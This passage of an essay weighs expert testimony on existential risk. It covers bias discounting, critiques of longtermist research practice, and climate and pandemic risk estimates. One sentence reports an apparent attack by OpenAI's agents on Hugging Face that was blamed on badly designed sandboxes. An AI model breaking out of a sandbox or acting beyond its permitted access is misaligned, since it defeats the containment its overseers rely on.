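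Xing is right that an appeal to unlimited intelligence can't replace evidence, especially when the aim is to write laws. A chess beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing a single move, but that expectation is based on a long record of games between strong and weak players. No comparable record exists for superintelligence. Xing's objections should substantially lower an outsider's estimate of the risk over the next few years, when an AI would still depend on human laboratories and suppliers. They matter less for a time when robots do most physical work.

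Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who works on nuclear risk, thinks programmers come to expect limitless progress because making a computer spring to life is seductive. If he is right, the same experience could also make LeCun too confident that he knows how to build an obedient machine.

### Discounting both sides

An outsider who finds evidence of bias should move back towards what she believed before she heard the testimony, and no further. In the earlier example, an unbiased expert warned 80% of the time if the danger was real and 20% if it wasn't, which multiplied the odds by four. Now suppose that incentives lead half of those who would otherwise stay quiet to warn anyway:

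- If the danger is real, 90% of experts warn.
- If it isn't, 60% do.
- A warning therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

If everyone with an incentive to warn about AI did so regardless of the actual risk, their warnings would not change the probability that AI is dangerous. Proof that Anthropic profits from fear of AI would therefore not show that AI is safe.

A bias towards silence, by contrast, makes silence less informative without weakening warnings. If incentives keep half of the would-be warners quiet, then 40% of experts warn when the danger is real and 10% when it isn't, so a warning still multiplies the odds by four. There is therefore no reason to discount the warnings of people who speak against their own interests for bias. An unbiased expert's failure to warn would divide the odds by four, but with this bias it divides them by only 1.5.

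Anyone who discounts Hubinger because his employer may gain from talk of powerful AI should also discount Huang, whose company sells the chips, and the Pentagon official, whose government wants to beat China. Khlaaf's institute has a stake too, because it studies what AI companies are doing to society now and competes with talk of extinction for the public's attention. If safety researchers' testimony deserves less weight because worry drew them to their field, ML researchers' testimony also deserves less, because a lack of worry may have drawn them to theirs. Coxon gave up his shares, so his warning needs a smaller discount for money than Hubinger's, but it needs the same discount for his having spent his working life among people who already believed it.

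## Do longtermist writers dismiss domain experts?

Outsiders often learn about the case for AI risk from books, reports and blog posts by longtermists. If those writers ignore specialists who disagree with them, their readers get a filtered version of expert opinion without knowing it. Critics have complained that longtermist organisations give specialist work to non-specialists, rely on blog posts instead of peer-reviewed research, mistake agreement and seniority for expertise, and ignore whole disciplines. Most of these critics belong to effective altruism or have worked close to it. They know the organisations well, but much of their evidence is personal experience that nobody else can check.

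### Who gets the specialist work

In 2021 Open Philanthropy commissioned a report on whether cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, could become cheap and plentiful enough to replace a large share of the meat people eat. It chose David Humbird, who has a doctorate in chemical engineering and long experience estimating the costs of industrial processes. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum later contrasted this choice with the foundation's reports on AI. Cotra, who estimated when transformative AI would arrive, had a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and Carlsmith had trained as a philosopher. The member asked why Open Philanthropy had not found an expert in AI or computational neuroscience to be the lead author.

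When someone asked for names, the critic suggested Hinton, the most cited AI researcher on Google Scholar, and Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist. Another commenter pointed out that Hinton usually declined to predict more than five years ahead. A report on when transformative AI will arrive needs an author willing to guess, and citation counts don't measure that willingness.

Several people replied that neither report belonged to a single field. One said the same of *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill, which the critic had praised as an ideal match of author and subject. MacAskill discusses the abolition of slavery, a question for historians, and the size of extinction risks, also outside his specialty. He consulted many experts on such matters.

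This reply is correct, but it is a better argument for a team than for a lone generalist. As a model for such a team, the critic proposed the review of the economics of climate change that the British government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to lead in 2005. A team of Treasury economists wrote it, with academics as consultants, and a scientific institute reviewed the climate science. Cotra had two ML researchers as advisers, Christiano and Amodei, who could catch technical errors. But both had already published on the dangers of AI, so they were not the most likely people to challenge her report's starting assumptions.

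Other commenters doubted that AI experts are good at forecasting AI. One couldn't think of anybody who could have predicted what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be able to do. Another contrasted AI with climate science, where forecasting is part of the job. The 2022 tournament partly supports them, since its experts underestimated AI progress. But the superforecasters underestimated it even more. A weak record among specialists is a reason to prefer generalists only if the generalists have a better one, and nobody has compared the two on long-range questions about AI.

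The complaint that longtermists don't care what specialists think is harder to defend. AI Impacts, despite its ties to the AI safety community, offered thousands of AI researchers money for their opinions, which people who wanted to dismiss those researchers would be unlikely to do. Still, a short questionnaire limits specialists to questions someone else chose, while the lead author of a report can decide that the questions are wrong.

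### Specialists who stay away

One commenter had a less flattering explanation for the shortage of specialists. Specialists who were eager to connect their knowledge to the future of humanity would already be taking part in EA discussions, the commenter wrote, so a specialist's absence is often evidence of a lack of interest in the questions. The commenter added that when somebody drags specialists into a debate, they say foolish things because they underestimate how much thought has gone into it.

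There is some truth in this, since most of the experts Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence, and people can't have refuted an argument they haven't encountered. But critics object that longtermists can use this reasoning to dismiss almost any specialist who disagrees. Specialists who stay silent can be described as uninterested, and those who join the debate and object can be described as underestimating the subject, so the only specialists whose opinions count are those who join in and accept most of the framework.

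Suppose that 80 of 100 specialists reject an argument and 20 accept it. If half of the supporters but only one in twenty of the opponents join the discussion, ten supporters and four opponents take part. The participants see 71% support among "engaged" experts, although only 20% of the field accepts the argument. If they assume that the other 86 specialists are not interested, they will never discover the error.

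Specialists may have other reasons to keep away. About ten anonymous members of EA, in a long critique of it published in January 2023, say they personally know of many people with expertise in neglected fields, from undergraduates to senior academics, who tried to contribute and gave up. Others may consider the arguments too weak to deserve a reply. Thorstad reports that an editor of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper criticising some mathematical arguments that AI would seek power. The editor called much of the material it criticised "bad philosophy of mind and futurism" and worried that even a critical paper could make it look respectable. According to Thorstad, this is the most common reason leading journals give for rejecting his criticisms of EA.

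The editor's policy is also self-sealing. If journals won't print refutations of bad arguments, readers can't tell whether academics have examined the arguments or merely dislike them, so academics' silence is poor evidence either way. In the AI Impacts survey, even researchers who had hardly thought about AI risk were as worried as their colleagues. Many of the specialists who never visit an EA forum may therefore be neither bored nor hostile, though finding out would require asking them.

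### Blog posts in place of journals

Thorstad (2023) makes the case about publishing in most detail in *Epistemics*, a series of blog posts on how effective altruists form and spread beliefs. Many of effective altruists' best-known writings first appeared on blogs and forums or as foundation reports. Some of the writers were young, had no doctorate and had published little.

He compares this with peer review at an academic journal. The editor sends a manuscript to at least two specialists, who usually have a doctorate and publications in the field. The author doesn't learn who they are, so they can be frank. They recommend that the editor accept the paper, reject it or demand changes, and there can be several rounds of this before anyone else reads it. On a forum, anyone can comment, but only after publication, and the author can ignore the comments.

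Thorstad cites Li and Agha (2015) as evidence that the journal system works. They studied projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2005, and found that those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers at four leading economics journals later attracted more citations if referees had recommended them more strongly. But citations measure how much other academics use a paper, not whether it is correct. One researcher, who re-examines academic studies that foundations might rely on, finds a serious problem about half the time, such as an error in the code or a result that disappears when he adds more data. Such problems may be rarer in randomised trials, which are a minority of the studies he checks. When he sends his findings to the journals that published the studies, the editors usually don't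 seem interested.

Peer review is therefore still a filter, though an imperfect one, and Thorstad says it changes his own work. He spends about four hours on a typical blog post and about four months on a typical paper.

A doctoral student at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10% but still defended peer review. He thought researchers should investigate a claim that would matter if true, wherever it appears, but policymakers should wait until independent experts have reviewed it. On this view, if a president had read LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, before *Superintelligence* came out and chosen not to act on what he read, he would have made an unfortunate mistake by following a rule that usually served him well.

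The student had put his own argument through peer review. A journal connected with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published his case that sufficiently advanced AI systems that learn from rewards would, under certain conditions, very likely kill everyone. So reviewers don't automatically reject such claims. But he knew of no peer-reviewed argument that systems trained only to imitate humans would probably do the same, although he thought many safety researchers believed it. This matters because language models begin by learning to predict human writing. He suggested that a belief can spread through a community when people read that it is "worth looking into", hear others repeat this, and gradually come to treat it as established.

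Thorstad goes too far when he claims that almost any faculty member at a leading university would share his low opinion of the movement's research. He cites no survey, and his claim doesn't seem to hold for AI researchers, at least. More than half of those Grace and her co-authors surveyed took Stuart Russell's argument about misaligned AI very seriously, though they could still think that most blog posts about it are bad.

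Whether longtermists read peer-reviewed criticism is a separate question from whether they write peer-reviewed papers. Thorstad has published several critical papers in academic journals, including one in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy, on mistakes in calculating the value of reducing existential risk. One mistake is to ignore the risks that remain afterwards. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century. It can then expect to survive four more centuries on average:

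(1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4

If people cut the risk in this century alone to 19%, the expected number rises only to

0.81 × (1 + 4) = 4.05

which is a gain of about five years, not the billions of years that appear in some longtermist calculations. The gain is astronomical only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, so longtermists need evidence that it will.

A philosopher who follows Thorstad's work wrote in late 2024 or soon afterwards that the main longtermist organisations seemed to have acknowledged the *Ethics* paper briefly and then ignored it. He had expected them to correct their models or publish new ones, had seen neither, and asked readers to send him any examples. This is one person's impression, but it is easier to test than a general complaint about insularity, because a single revised model would count against it. The fourth and fifth parts of *Epistemics* make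 a related complaint, that effective altruists now do less of the cost-effectiveness analysis that first made the movement known.

### What outside reviewers can change

Open Philanthropy's reports are a partial exception, because the foundation often asked outsiders to review them. Thorstad still doesn't consider this equivalent to peer review. The foundation paid the reviewers and told authors who had reviewed their work, so reviewers who wanted to stay on good terms with either had a reason to soften their criticism. Reviewers couldn't reject a report or insist on changes, and Thorstad had never heard of the foundation scrapping one after bad reviews. He later commented that the academic reviews were not all enthusiastic and that the foundation didn't always act on them.

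The reviews of Carlsmith's report are limited evidence that reviewers can dissent even when they are paid and their reviews are made public. Thorstad's estimate was the lowest of the twelve that Open Philanthropy published, and he disagreed with the report almost completely. Journals seldom publish that kind of disagreement.

Evidence that the reviews changed anything is harder to find. Carlsmith raised his estimate in 2022, perhaps for good reasons, although the median reviewer's estimate was lower than his original one. A journal editor could have made him answer the most sceptical reviewers before publication, though no revision could have satisfied both Thorstad and Soares, who gave the highest estimate.

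The choice of reviewers matters as much as their powers. The commenter who attributed specialists' absence to a lack of interest also suspected that Open Philanthropy picked reviewers interested enough in EA thinking to engage with it carefully. He admitted that this could bias the results but saw no point in paying experts who would misrepresent the work. A foundation could reduce this bias by paying a few reviewers who had never written about the subject to spend a week on the argument before judging it.

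Smaller organisations have less to spend on review. A researcher at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, described reviewing reports with his team for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. He checked the main assumptions and calculations, but not necessarily whether the report had interpreted the underlying studies correctly. He said it is hard to find reviewers who understand the work and don't already belong to the movement. When his own institute asked outside academics for full written reviews, the academics agreed as a favour. The institute offered to show donors the reviews, but none asked to see one.

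Another forum member suggested a prize of a few thousand dollars for any doctoral student who found an important mistake. The researcher replied that running a competition takes a lot of staff time and is most useful to organisations with the least confidence in their research. Those organisations may also be the least likely to hold one.

The Unjournal, which works outside the academic journals and focuses on quantitative research, publishes evaluators' reports and ratings alongside the authors' responses. A low rating can't stop a paper from appearing, but readers can see it. This would solve the problem of reviewers having no influence, provided that some evaluators don't share the authors' assumptions.

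### Agreement and seniority

The anonymous critics of January 2023 wrote more than 20,000 words, most of them before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. The critics object most to the term "value-aligned", which employers and funders in EA use as if it meant only wanting to do good effectively. They say it really means accepting a package of views, including longtermism, a broadly utilitarian ethics and the habit of attaching a probability to every belief. They also say that organisations hire inexperienced people who accept these views over experienced outsiders who don't.

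The critics' most concrete example is Bankman-Fried. A leading EA podcast interviewed him for three and a half hours, and people asked for his opinions on everything from AI safety to theories of history, although his only distinction was having made a lot of money. The example is a fair criticism of the interviewers' judgment, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed their estimate of AI risk because of what he said.

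The Effective Altruism Forum also gives more voting power to members whose posts and comments have earned more approval, and some can cast a vote worth ten or even sixteen ordinary ones. A comment with fifteen votes and a score of −5 may have thirteen ordinary upvotes and two downvotes worth nine points each. The site hides comments whose scores fall too low, so two senior members could hide a comment that most voters liked. The critics want one vote per person. But experienced members may also be better at spotting nonsense, and the critics have no figures on how often specialists' comments are hidden this way, though someone could collect them from the forum's voting records.

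Thorstad is more concerned about celebrities. In his sixth instalment, which an unofficial account reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, he re-examines Yudkowsky's claim that Japan's central bank had cost the country trillions of dollars. Matthew Barnett checked the official statistics and found that Japan's real output had not been falling before the bank changed its policy in 2013, except during the global financial crisis. Output grew by about 2% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky had relied on, thought the new policy did help growth but that "trillions of dollars" was excessive.

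Yudkowsky was therefore probably right about the direction and much too confident about the size, an easy mistake for an amateur following one expert. But the correction appeared on LessWrong, which he helped to found, and a community that treated him as infallible would not have published it there. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which warns readers not to rely too heavily on his record, also appeared on the movement's own forum.

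Thorstad's other example concerns Robin Hanson, an economist who was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson gives substantial weight to the possibility that secret groups on Earth or beyond it are behind some UFO sightings. He rejects the usual explanation, human error, by saying only that it "clearly" can't explain most of the strong reports and telling readers who disagree to pay more attention. Thorstad is right that this is hardly an argument. However, he doesn't show that other effective altruists accepted the conclusion because Hanson is prominent, which he would need to do to support his charge about deference.

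He ends by asking whether predictions of high existential risk have the extraordinary evidence that extraordinary claims need. The more improbable a claim is to begin with, the more evidence it needs. If half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, a 10% estimate is no longer extraordinary in the way that a claim of alien visitors is, although a prediction of near-certain disaster still is.

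*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a recent defence of the movement, is by an employee of Forethought, a research organisation close to it. He used to wonder whether people had adopted the movement's central ideas because they were accurate or merely because they were popular, but getting to know its leading figures reassured him. He writes that more than a decade of full-time work went into *What We Owe the Future*, and that MacAskill, its author, would immediately raise strong objections to arguments the employee had been considering for days. Toby Ord has published in mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and has produced what the employee considers the best arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion, even though Ord thinks one is reasonably likely.

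Ord's willingness to argue against a view he takes seriously is evidence of intellectual honesty. But the employee concludes that people should treat what Ord or MacAskill says in a talk as an expert's considered judgment, and being clever and careful doesn't make someone an expert on engineered pandemics. The political commentators Tetlock studied were clever, yet their forecasts were poor. The employee also formed his opinion after joining the people he was judging.

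He could reply that only an insider can judge. *Ingroup Deference* suggests that groups may differ in how well they acquire information, and that it can take years of close contact to find out how good a particular group is. Members could then reasonably trust their own group more than outsiders do. But ML researchers have spent years with other ML researchers, and climate scientists with other climate scientists, so each group could use the same argument to prefer itself. Years of contact also produce friendship and loyalty. An outsider can't use the members' trust as evidence unless the members can point to something she can check, such as forecasts that came true.

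### Disciplines left unread

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers, criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its followers list separate dangers such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, estimate how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe, and try to reduce them one at a time. The anonymous critics of 2023 developed the objection further and named three neglected disciplines: disaster risk reduction, futures studies, and science and technology studies.

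Disaster researchers separate a hazard, such as an earthquake, from people's vulnerability to it. The same earthquake kills far more people where buildings are weak and hospitals are few. According to the critics, decades ago these researchers stopped studying hazards one by one, because reducing vulnerability also protects people from dangers nobody has predicted. For AI, this approach would mean asking how many power stations, laboratories and payment systems an AI could disable or take over, as well as whether its goals match ours.

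This complaint is stronger than the one about hiring, because it concerns a part of the problem where longtermists have no better experts of their own. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that an AI disaster would grow until humanity lost control, depends partly on how failures spread and how societies contain them, which disaster researchers study. Their evidence is limited here because a hostile AI might look for the weakest target, which an earthquake doesn't do. But that is a reason to adapt the discipline's methods rather than ignore them.

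Scholars of futures studies saw serious limits in long-range numerical forecasting as early as the 1960s and 1970s. They now use scenarios and war games alongside forecasts, or instead of them, to explore possibilities that nobody had thought to give a probability. The critics wrote in 2023 that few effective altruists seemed to know the discipline existed. Some people working on AI risk have since adopted similar tools. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel to imagine slow and rapid scenarios before giving any numbers.

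Science and technology studies examines how societies create technologies and live with them. One of its ideas, the "normal accident", holds that failures are inherent in complex technical systems. LeCun attributed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to badly designed sandboxes. Someone who accepts the idea of normal accidents would find that explanation unsatisfying, because they would expect some sandboxes to fail even at a careful company. They would also ask what happens after a sandbox fails.

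The critics also prefer to do what planners often do under deep uncertainty, which is to look for a robust policy that does reasonably well whatever happens, instead of the policy with the highest expected value. Suppose one project achieves 100 units of good if AI is the main danger and nothing otherwise, while another achieves 55 units either way. If the chance that AI is the main danger is 60%, the first project has the higher expected value, 60 against 55. Now suppose nobody knows whether the chance is 40% or 80%. A person who averages the two still gets 60% and chooses the first project. A planner who wants a robust result may choose the second, because the first project's expected value could be only 40.

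So the dispute is partly about whether to average over rough guesses at all. In a comment on *Effective Altruism's Implicit Epistemology*, a reader argues that being speculative is not a separate reason to discount a conclusion, because a scenario's conflict with common sense should already have lowered its probability. The argument is sound if the probabilities are reasonable, but critics worry that when hardly any data constrain the numbers, people can choose ones that justify what they already wanted to do.

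Effective altruists often talk about "the" expected value of a project as if it were a fact about the world, though on the usual view it depends on each person's beliefs. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, tries to make sense of this habit by suggesting a principle called Ideal Reflection, which says your beliefs should match what you expect an ideal version of yourself would believe. This gives estimates of expected value a target beyond one's present hunches. The principle also gives longtermists a reason to take the complaint about disciplines seriously, since an ideal version of anyone who estimates the risk of catastrophe would presumably have read the research on disasters.

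None of the critics shows that reading work in these disciplines would lower estimates of AI risk. A disaster researcher might conclude that societies usually keep damage from spreading, or that tightly connected systems fail all at once. The critics object to longtermists' method, and their objection doesn't support the view that AI is harmless.

### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of their paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers in EA treated the arguments fairly and improved them. Cremer and Kemp report that others accused them of bad intentions or poor scholarship, and that some denied that a techno-utopian approach existed or that it dominated the field. The two say some of these same people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending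 donors who favoured that approach. They also say that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA.

They also allege a double standard, in which reviewers demanded a great deal of evidence for the paper's case that democratic decisions would make humanity safer, even though effective altruists had adopted some of their own central ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. One of those ideas is ranking problems by their importance, how easily people can make progress on them, and how few others are working on them. This comparison is more useful than the personal complaints because readers can look up what research supports each idea.

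This is Cremer and Kemp's account, and the hostile reviewers have not published theirs. Cremer and Kemp admit that they don't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Gertler, who worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and heard many private conversations among leaders and large donors, thinks they were not. He adds that Open Philanthropy can't withdraw funding it doesn't provide. MacAskill replied to Cremer and Kemp's post by apologising for what they had been through and offering to fund detailed criticism of EA and longtermism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, later paid for Thorstad's paper against the power-seeking arguments.

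Both accounts could be accurate. If 30 young researchers each see a one-in-five chance that a critical paper will end their funding, most of them may decide not to write one, even if no donor would have punished them. Gertler and MacAskill offer evidence about what donors intend, but that can't show how many papers went unwritten. The anonymous critics of 2023 said they hid their names out of the same fear. A donor could reduce the harm from such fears by letting people outside the movement decide which critical projects to fund, and by guaranteeing the money for several years.

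## Are climate scientists and biologists treated by the same standard?

The anonymous critics of 2023 also say that effective altruists cite experts unevenly, to justify positions they have already taken. When Stuart Russell warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, people point out that he co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The critics write that effective altruists ignore or even pillory earth scientists of similar standing, such as Tim Lenton and Johan Rockström, when they say the same about the climate. Lenton directs the Global Systems Institute at the University of Exeter, and Rockström works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

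The critics see a similar inconsistency in how effective altruists use official bodies. Effective altruists quote moderate statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, to argue that climate change isn't an existential risk. But the critics say a similar panel on AI would be very unlikely to take a position as extreme as that of most prominent effective altruists. The AI Impacts surveys support this claim, because researchers' estimates vary so widely that a panel that had to agree on a text could hardly have settled on 10%.

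### What longtermists have said about the climate

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, compared with about 1 in 10 for AI. Torres (2022), a philosopher and critic of longtermism, notes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Ord relied partly on unpublished research by John Halstead, a former colleague, for the climate figure.

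Halstead later wrote a book-length climate report as part of the research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He first estimates emissions, then the warming they would cause, then the damage. Because clean technology and climate policy have improved, he expects emissions far below RCP8.5, the worst scenario climate scientists commonly use. On current policies, he thinks the most likely warming is about 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. If people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover, the most likely warming would be 7°C.

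Halstead thinks the most plausible direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest that this would take at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with about 415 when he wrote, and he thinks burning all the recoverable fuel could not produce that much. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter several times without a runaway greenhouse effect. He struggled to get his estimate of the risk of direct extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

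Halstead's report describes flooding, drought and heat that will fall mainly on poor countries, which did least to cause them. He also takes seriously a model in which cloud cover breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million, adding another 8°C of warming. He thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die if that happened, but that emissions are now unlikely to rise enough to cause it.

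MacAskill's best guess was that farming would still be possible after 15°C of warming, because in most regions the heat would not pass the lethal limits for crops. When Torres showed this passage to Lenton, he called it "complete nonsense" and said that even 3°C would bring major challenges for agriculture. The climatologist Michael Mann called the argument "bizarre and Panglossian" and cited IPCC findings that 2 to 3°C would probably cause huge crop losses in the tropics.

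Neither reply quite addresses whether any large-scale farming would survive, but a reader's comment below the article does. The reader argues that MacAskill used the wrong threshold, because temperatures of about 45 to 47°C kill a crop plant, but 30 to 34°C at flowering time can destroy nearly all of its yield. The reader adds that this was the main point of MacAskill's own source. If so, MacAskill misread specialists who had measurements he lacked, and a crop scientist could have corrected him.

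Ord has followed the specialists more closely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he explains why he now thinks the existential risk from climate change is lower than when he wrote *The Precipice*. Emissions are heading between the lower two of the four pathways that scientists had been using. The IPCC has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5 to 4.5°C, where it had been for 40 years, to 2.5 to 4°C. Under the old range, there was about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility.

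### Harm, collapse and extinction

In *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Lenton, Rockström and nine other researchers argue that scientists have neglected warming of 3°C or more and that climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or even extinction. Past climate changes contributed to the fall of societies and to mass extinctions. Future ones could provoke wars, spread disease or set off failures that reinforce each other across countries, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They could also leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. If emissions and population growth are fairly high, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now.

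*Climate Endgame* defines its terms more carefully than most contributions to the debate. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and it defines societal collapse and extinction separately. Kemp and colleagues avoid the usual definition of existential risk because it depends on what people value about humanity's long-term potential. They give no probability of extinction, but say that it is possible and that far too few people have studied it.

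Many of the apparent contradictions between longtermists and climate scientists disappear once the questions are separated:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would 2 to 3°C seriously damage tropical farming? | Mann: yes, very probably |
| Could climate change contribute to the deaths of a quarter of humanity? | Kemp and colleagues: yes, but they give no probability |
| Could it directly cause extinction? | Halstead: less than 1 in 100,000 over all time |
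| Could it cause an existential catastrophe within a century? | Ord, in 2020: about 1 in 1,000 |

A person could consistently accept all four answers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Climate change problem profile* wrote that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance of direct extinction from climate change. Another forum member had spoken to people at the IPCC and thought they were about as worried as AI experts. When asked what they had told him, he said they feared involuntary economic contraction if the world doesn't cut emissions soon, which would be terrible but far less severe than extinction.

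Halstead also asks where one more person or dollar would do the most good, given what everyone else is doing. He estimates that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change, including $10 billion from philanthropists, and far less on preventing catastrophes from AI or engineered viruses. Someone could believe everything in *Climate Endgame* and still agree with him that the next dollar should go elsewhere.

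### The conflict that remains

The remaining disagreement is mostly about indirect risks, such as a war that starts because harvests fail. Halstead's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe, and he struggles to get above 1 in 1,000. These figures come from his own model, and he warns that many of its inputs have almost no research behind them. The figures therefore depend on his judgment about wars between great powers, a subject on which climate scientists have no special authority either.

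Economic models offer little help. The best ones Halstead discusses suggest that 4°C of warming would do damage equivalent to losing about 5% of world output, but they leave out conflict and tipping points. In a discussion of *The most important climate change uncertainty*, its author replies to a critic that a model can't estimate the likelihood of something it excludes, but that this is no reason to think the risk of collapse is very high. Both points are correct. Halstead also accepts that the models have gaps, but thinks rising living standards will probably outweigh the damage the models omit.

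Climate specialists also disagree among themselves. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) reply to *Climate Endgame* that researchers already pay too much attention to implausible disasters. The two most extreme emissions scenarios account for about half of scenario mentions in the impact sections of recent IPCC assessments. On a more plausible high-emissions path, warming would probably be between 2.1 and 3.5°C by 2100. The projected damage from that much warming is roughly 2% to 15% of world output, with income per person still more than doubling in most countries.

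In Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Reply to Burgess et al*, the team behind *Climate Endgame* answers that catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming. Modest warming could be enough if societies are fragile or respond badly. They list five layers where things can go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent, the overall risk is

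1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The calculation assumes that one bad layer is enough. But high emissions harm nobody unless the climate responds, and a fragile society may survive if the impacts are mild. If all five layers had to go wrong, the same figures would give a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The right answer must be somewhere in between, and the 99% is only an illustration. Carlsmith and Soares had a similar disagreement about AI, over whether disaster or survival requires many things to happen.

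People who cite the same IPCC report can draw different estimates of risk from it. Ord says that climate sensitivity is 95% likely to be below 5°C, while *Climate Endgame* gives an 18% chance that it is above 4.5°C. If both were right, there would be about a 13% chance that it is between 4.5 and 5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the report's likely range, which ends at 4°C. An outsider who wants to defer to the IPCC on extreme warming would have to read the report itself.

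Longtermists therefore didn't have to reject climate science to reach a low estimate of extinction risk, since some specialists also think catastrophic scenarios get too much attention. Some people who study existential risk also worked with Lenton and Rockström. Two of their co-authors, Kemp at Cambridge and Goodwin Gibbins at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, were at institutes devoted to the subject. The critics have a better case against anyone who treats the IPCC's silence about extinction as a finding that it won't happen. *Climate Endgame* argues that the panel's consensus process encourages caution, and when it appeared, none of the IPCC's 14 special reports had covered catastrophic climate change.

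### What the acknowledgements prove

*What We Owe the Future* thanks 30 climate scientists for feedback and advice. Torres wrote to all but two of them and received 20 replies. None of the 20 said they had advised MacAskill on his controversial climate claims, and most added, without being asked, that they strongly disagreed with those claims. Five said they had almost certainly never been consulted.

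MacAskill disputed the last point in an email to the *Bulletin*, which printed his reply as an editor's note within the article. He said that one scientist had declined to take part and had been included by administrative error. He said the others had answered specific questions from a member of his research team, who hadn't told them that the questions were for a book. Halstead then sent the *Bulletin* a letter asking for a correction and an apology. He wrote that the team had consulted about 106 experts for the book, including four of the five scientists, and had contacted the fifth, who had no time to help. The *Bulletin* refused to correct the article because it thought the note gave readers enough balance.

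Both sides could be telling the truth. A scientist might answer an email about crop temperatures, later hear of a book by a philosopher he didn't know, and honestly say that nobody had consulted him on it. On Halstead's account, the team didn't invent its advisers, so the suggestion of misconduct was unfair. But MacAskill's explanation makes the acknowledgements weaker evidence, because advisers who didn't know about the book can't have checked its conclusions.

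Experts can advise an author without agreeing with them. If an author thanks every scientist who answers a question, those who would reject the book's conclusions are as likely to be listed as those who would accept them, so a name on the list leaves the odds in the earlier arithmetic unchanged. MacAskill's book says that its advisers don't necessarily agree with him and that the errors are his own, but a long list of professors may still reassure readers.

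The unprompted disagreement is more informative than the dispute over who received an email. Torres chose to quote Lenton and Kemp, who had just published a paper on catastrophic warming and were likely to object, but MacAskill's team had chosen the scientists in the acknowledgements. Torres's email may have influenced those scientists' replies, since Halstead says Torres misleadingly told them that the acknowledgements were false. Even so, a claim about crops deserves little weight when most of the replies come from people who strongly reject it. The replies are much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, which Torres doesn't report asking the scientists to estimate.

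### Engineered pandemics

On biology, critics complain that longtermists are more alarmed than the specialists. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview about his book, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He therefore considered engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous to humanity's future. He put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, so he did not dismiss it relative to natural pandemics.

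Ord gives some of his reasons in a later essay. He worries about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, because pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise. Biotechnology is also becoming easier to use, and language models may speed this up. Few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that someone will try grows with the number who could. Ord also describes progress in defence. Experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one.

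These are good reasons to expect worse pandemics than nature produces, but they don't show how a pathogen would reach everyone, including people on remote islands, or prevent the survivors from rebuilding. In a series of blog posts arguing that leading effective altruists exaggerate existential risks, Thorstad objects that a severe biological attack is much easier to imagine than one that ends humanity's prospects, and that estimates like Ord's come with little evidence for the step from one to the other.

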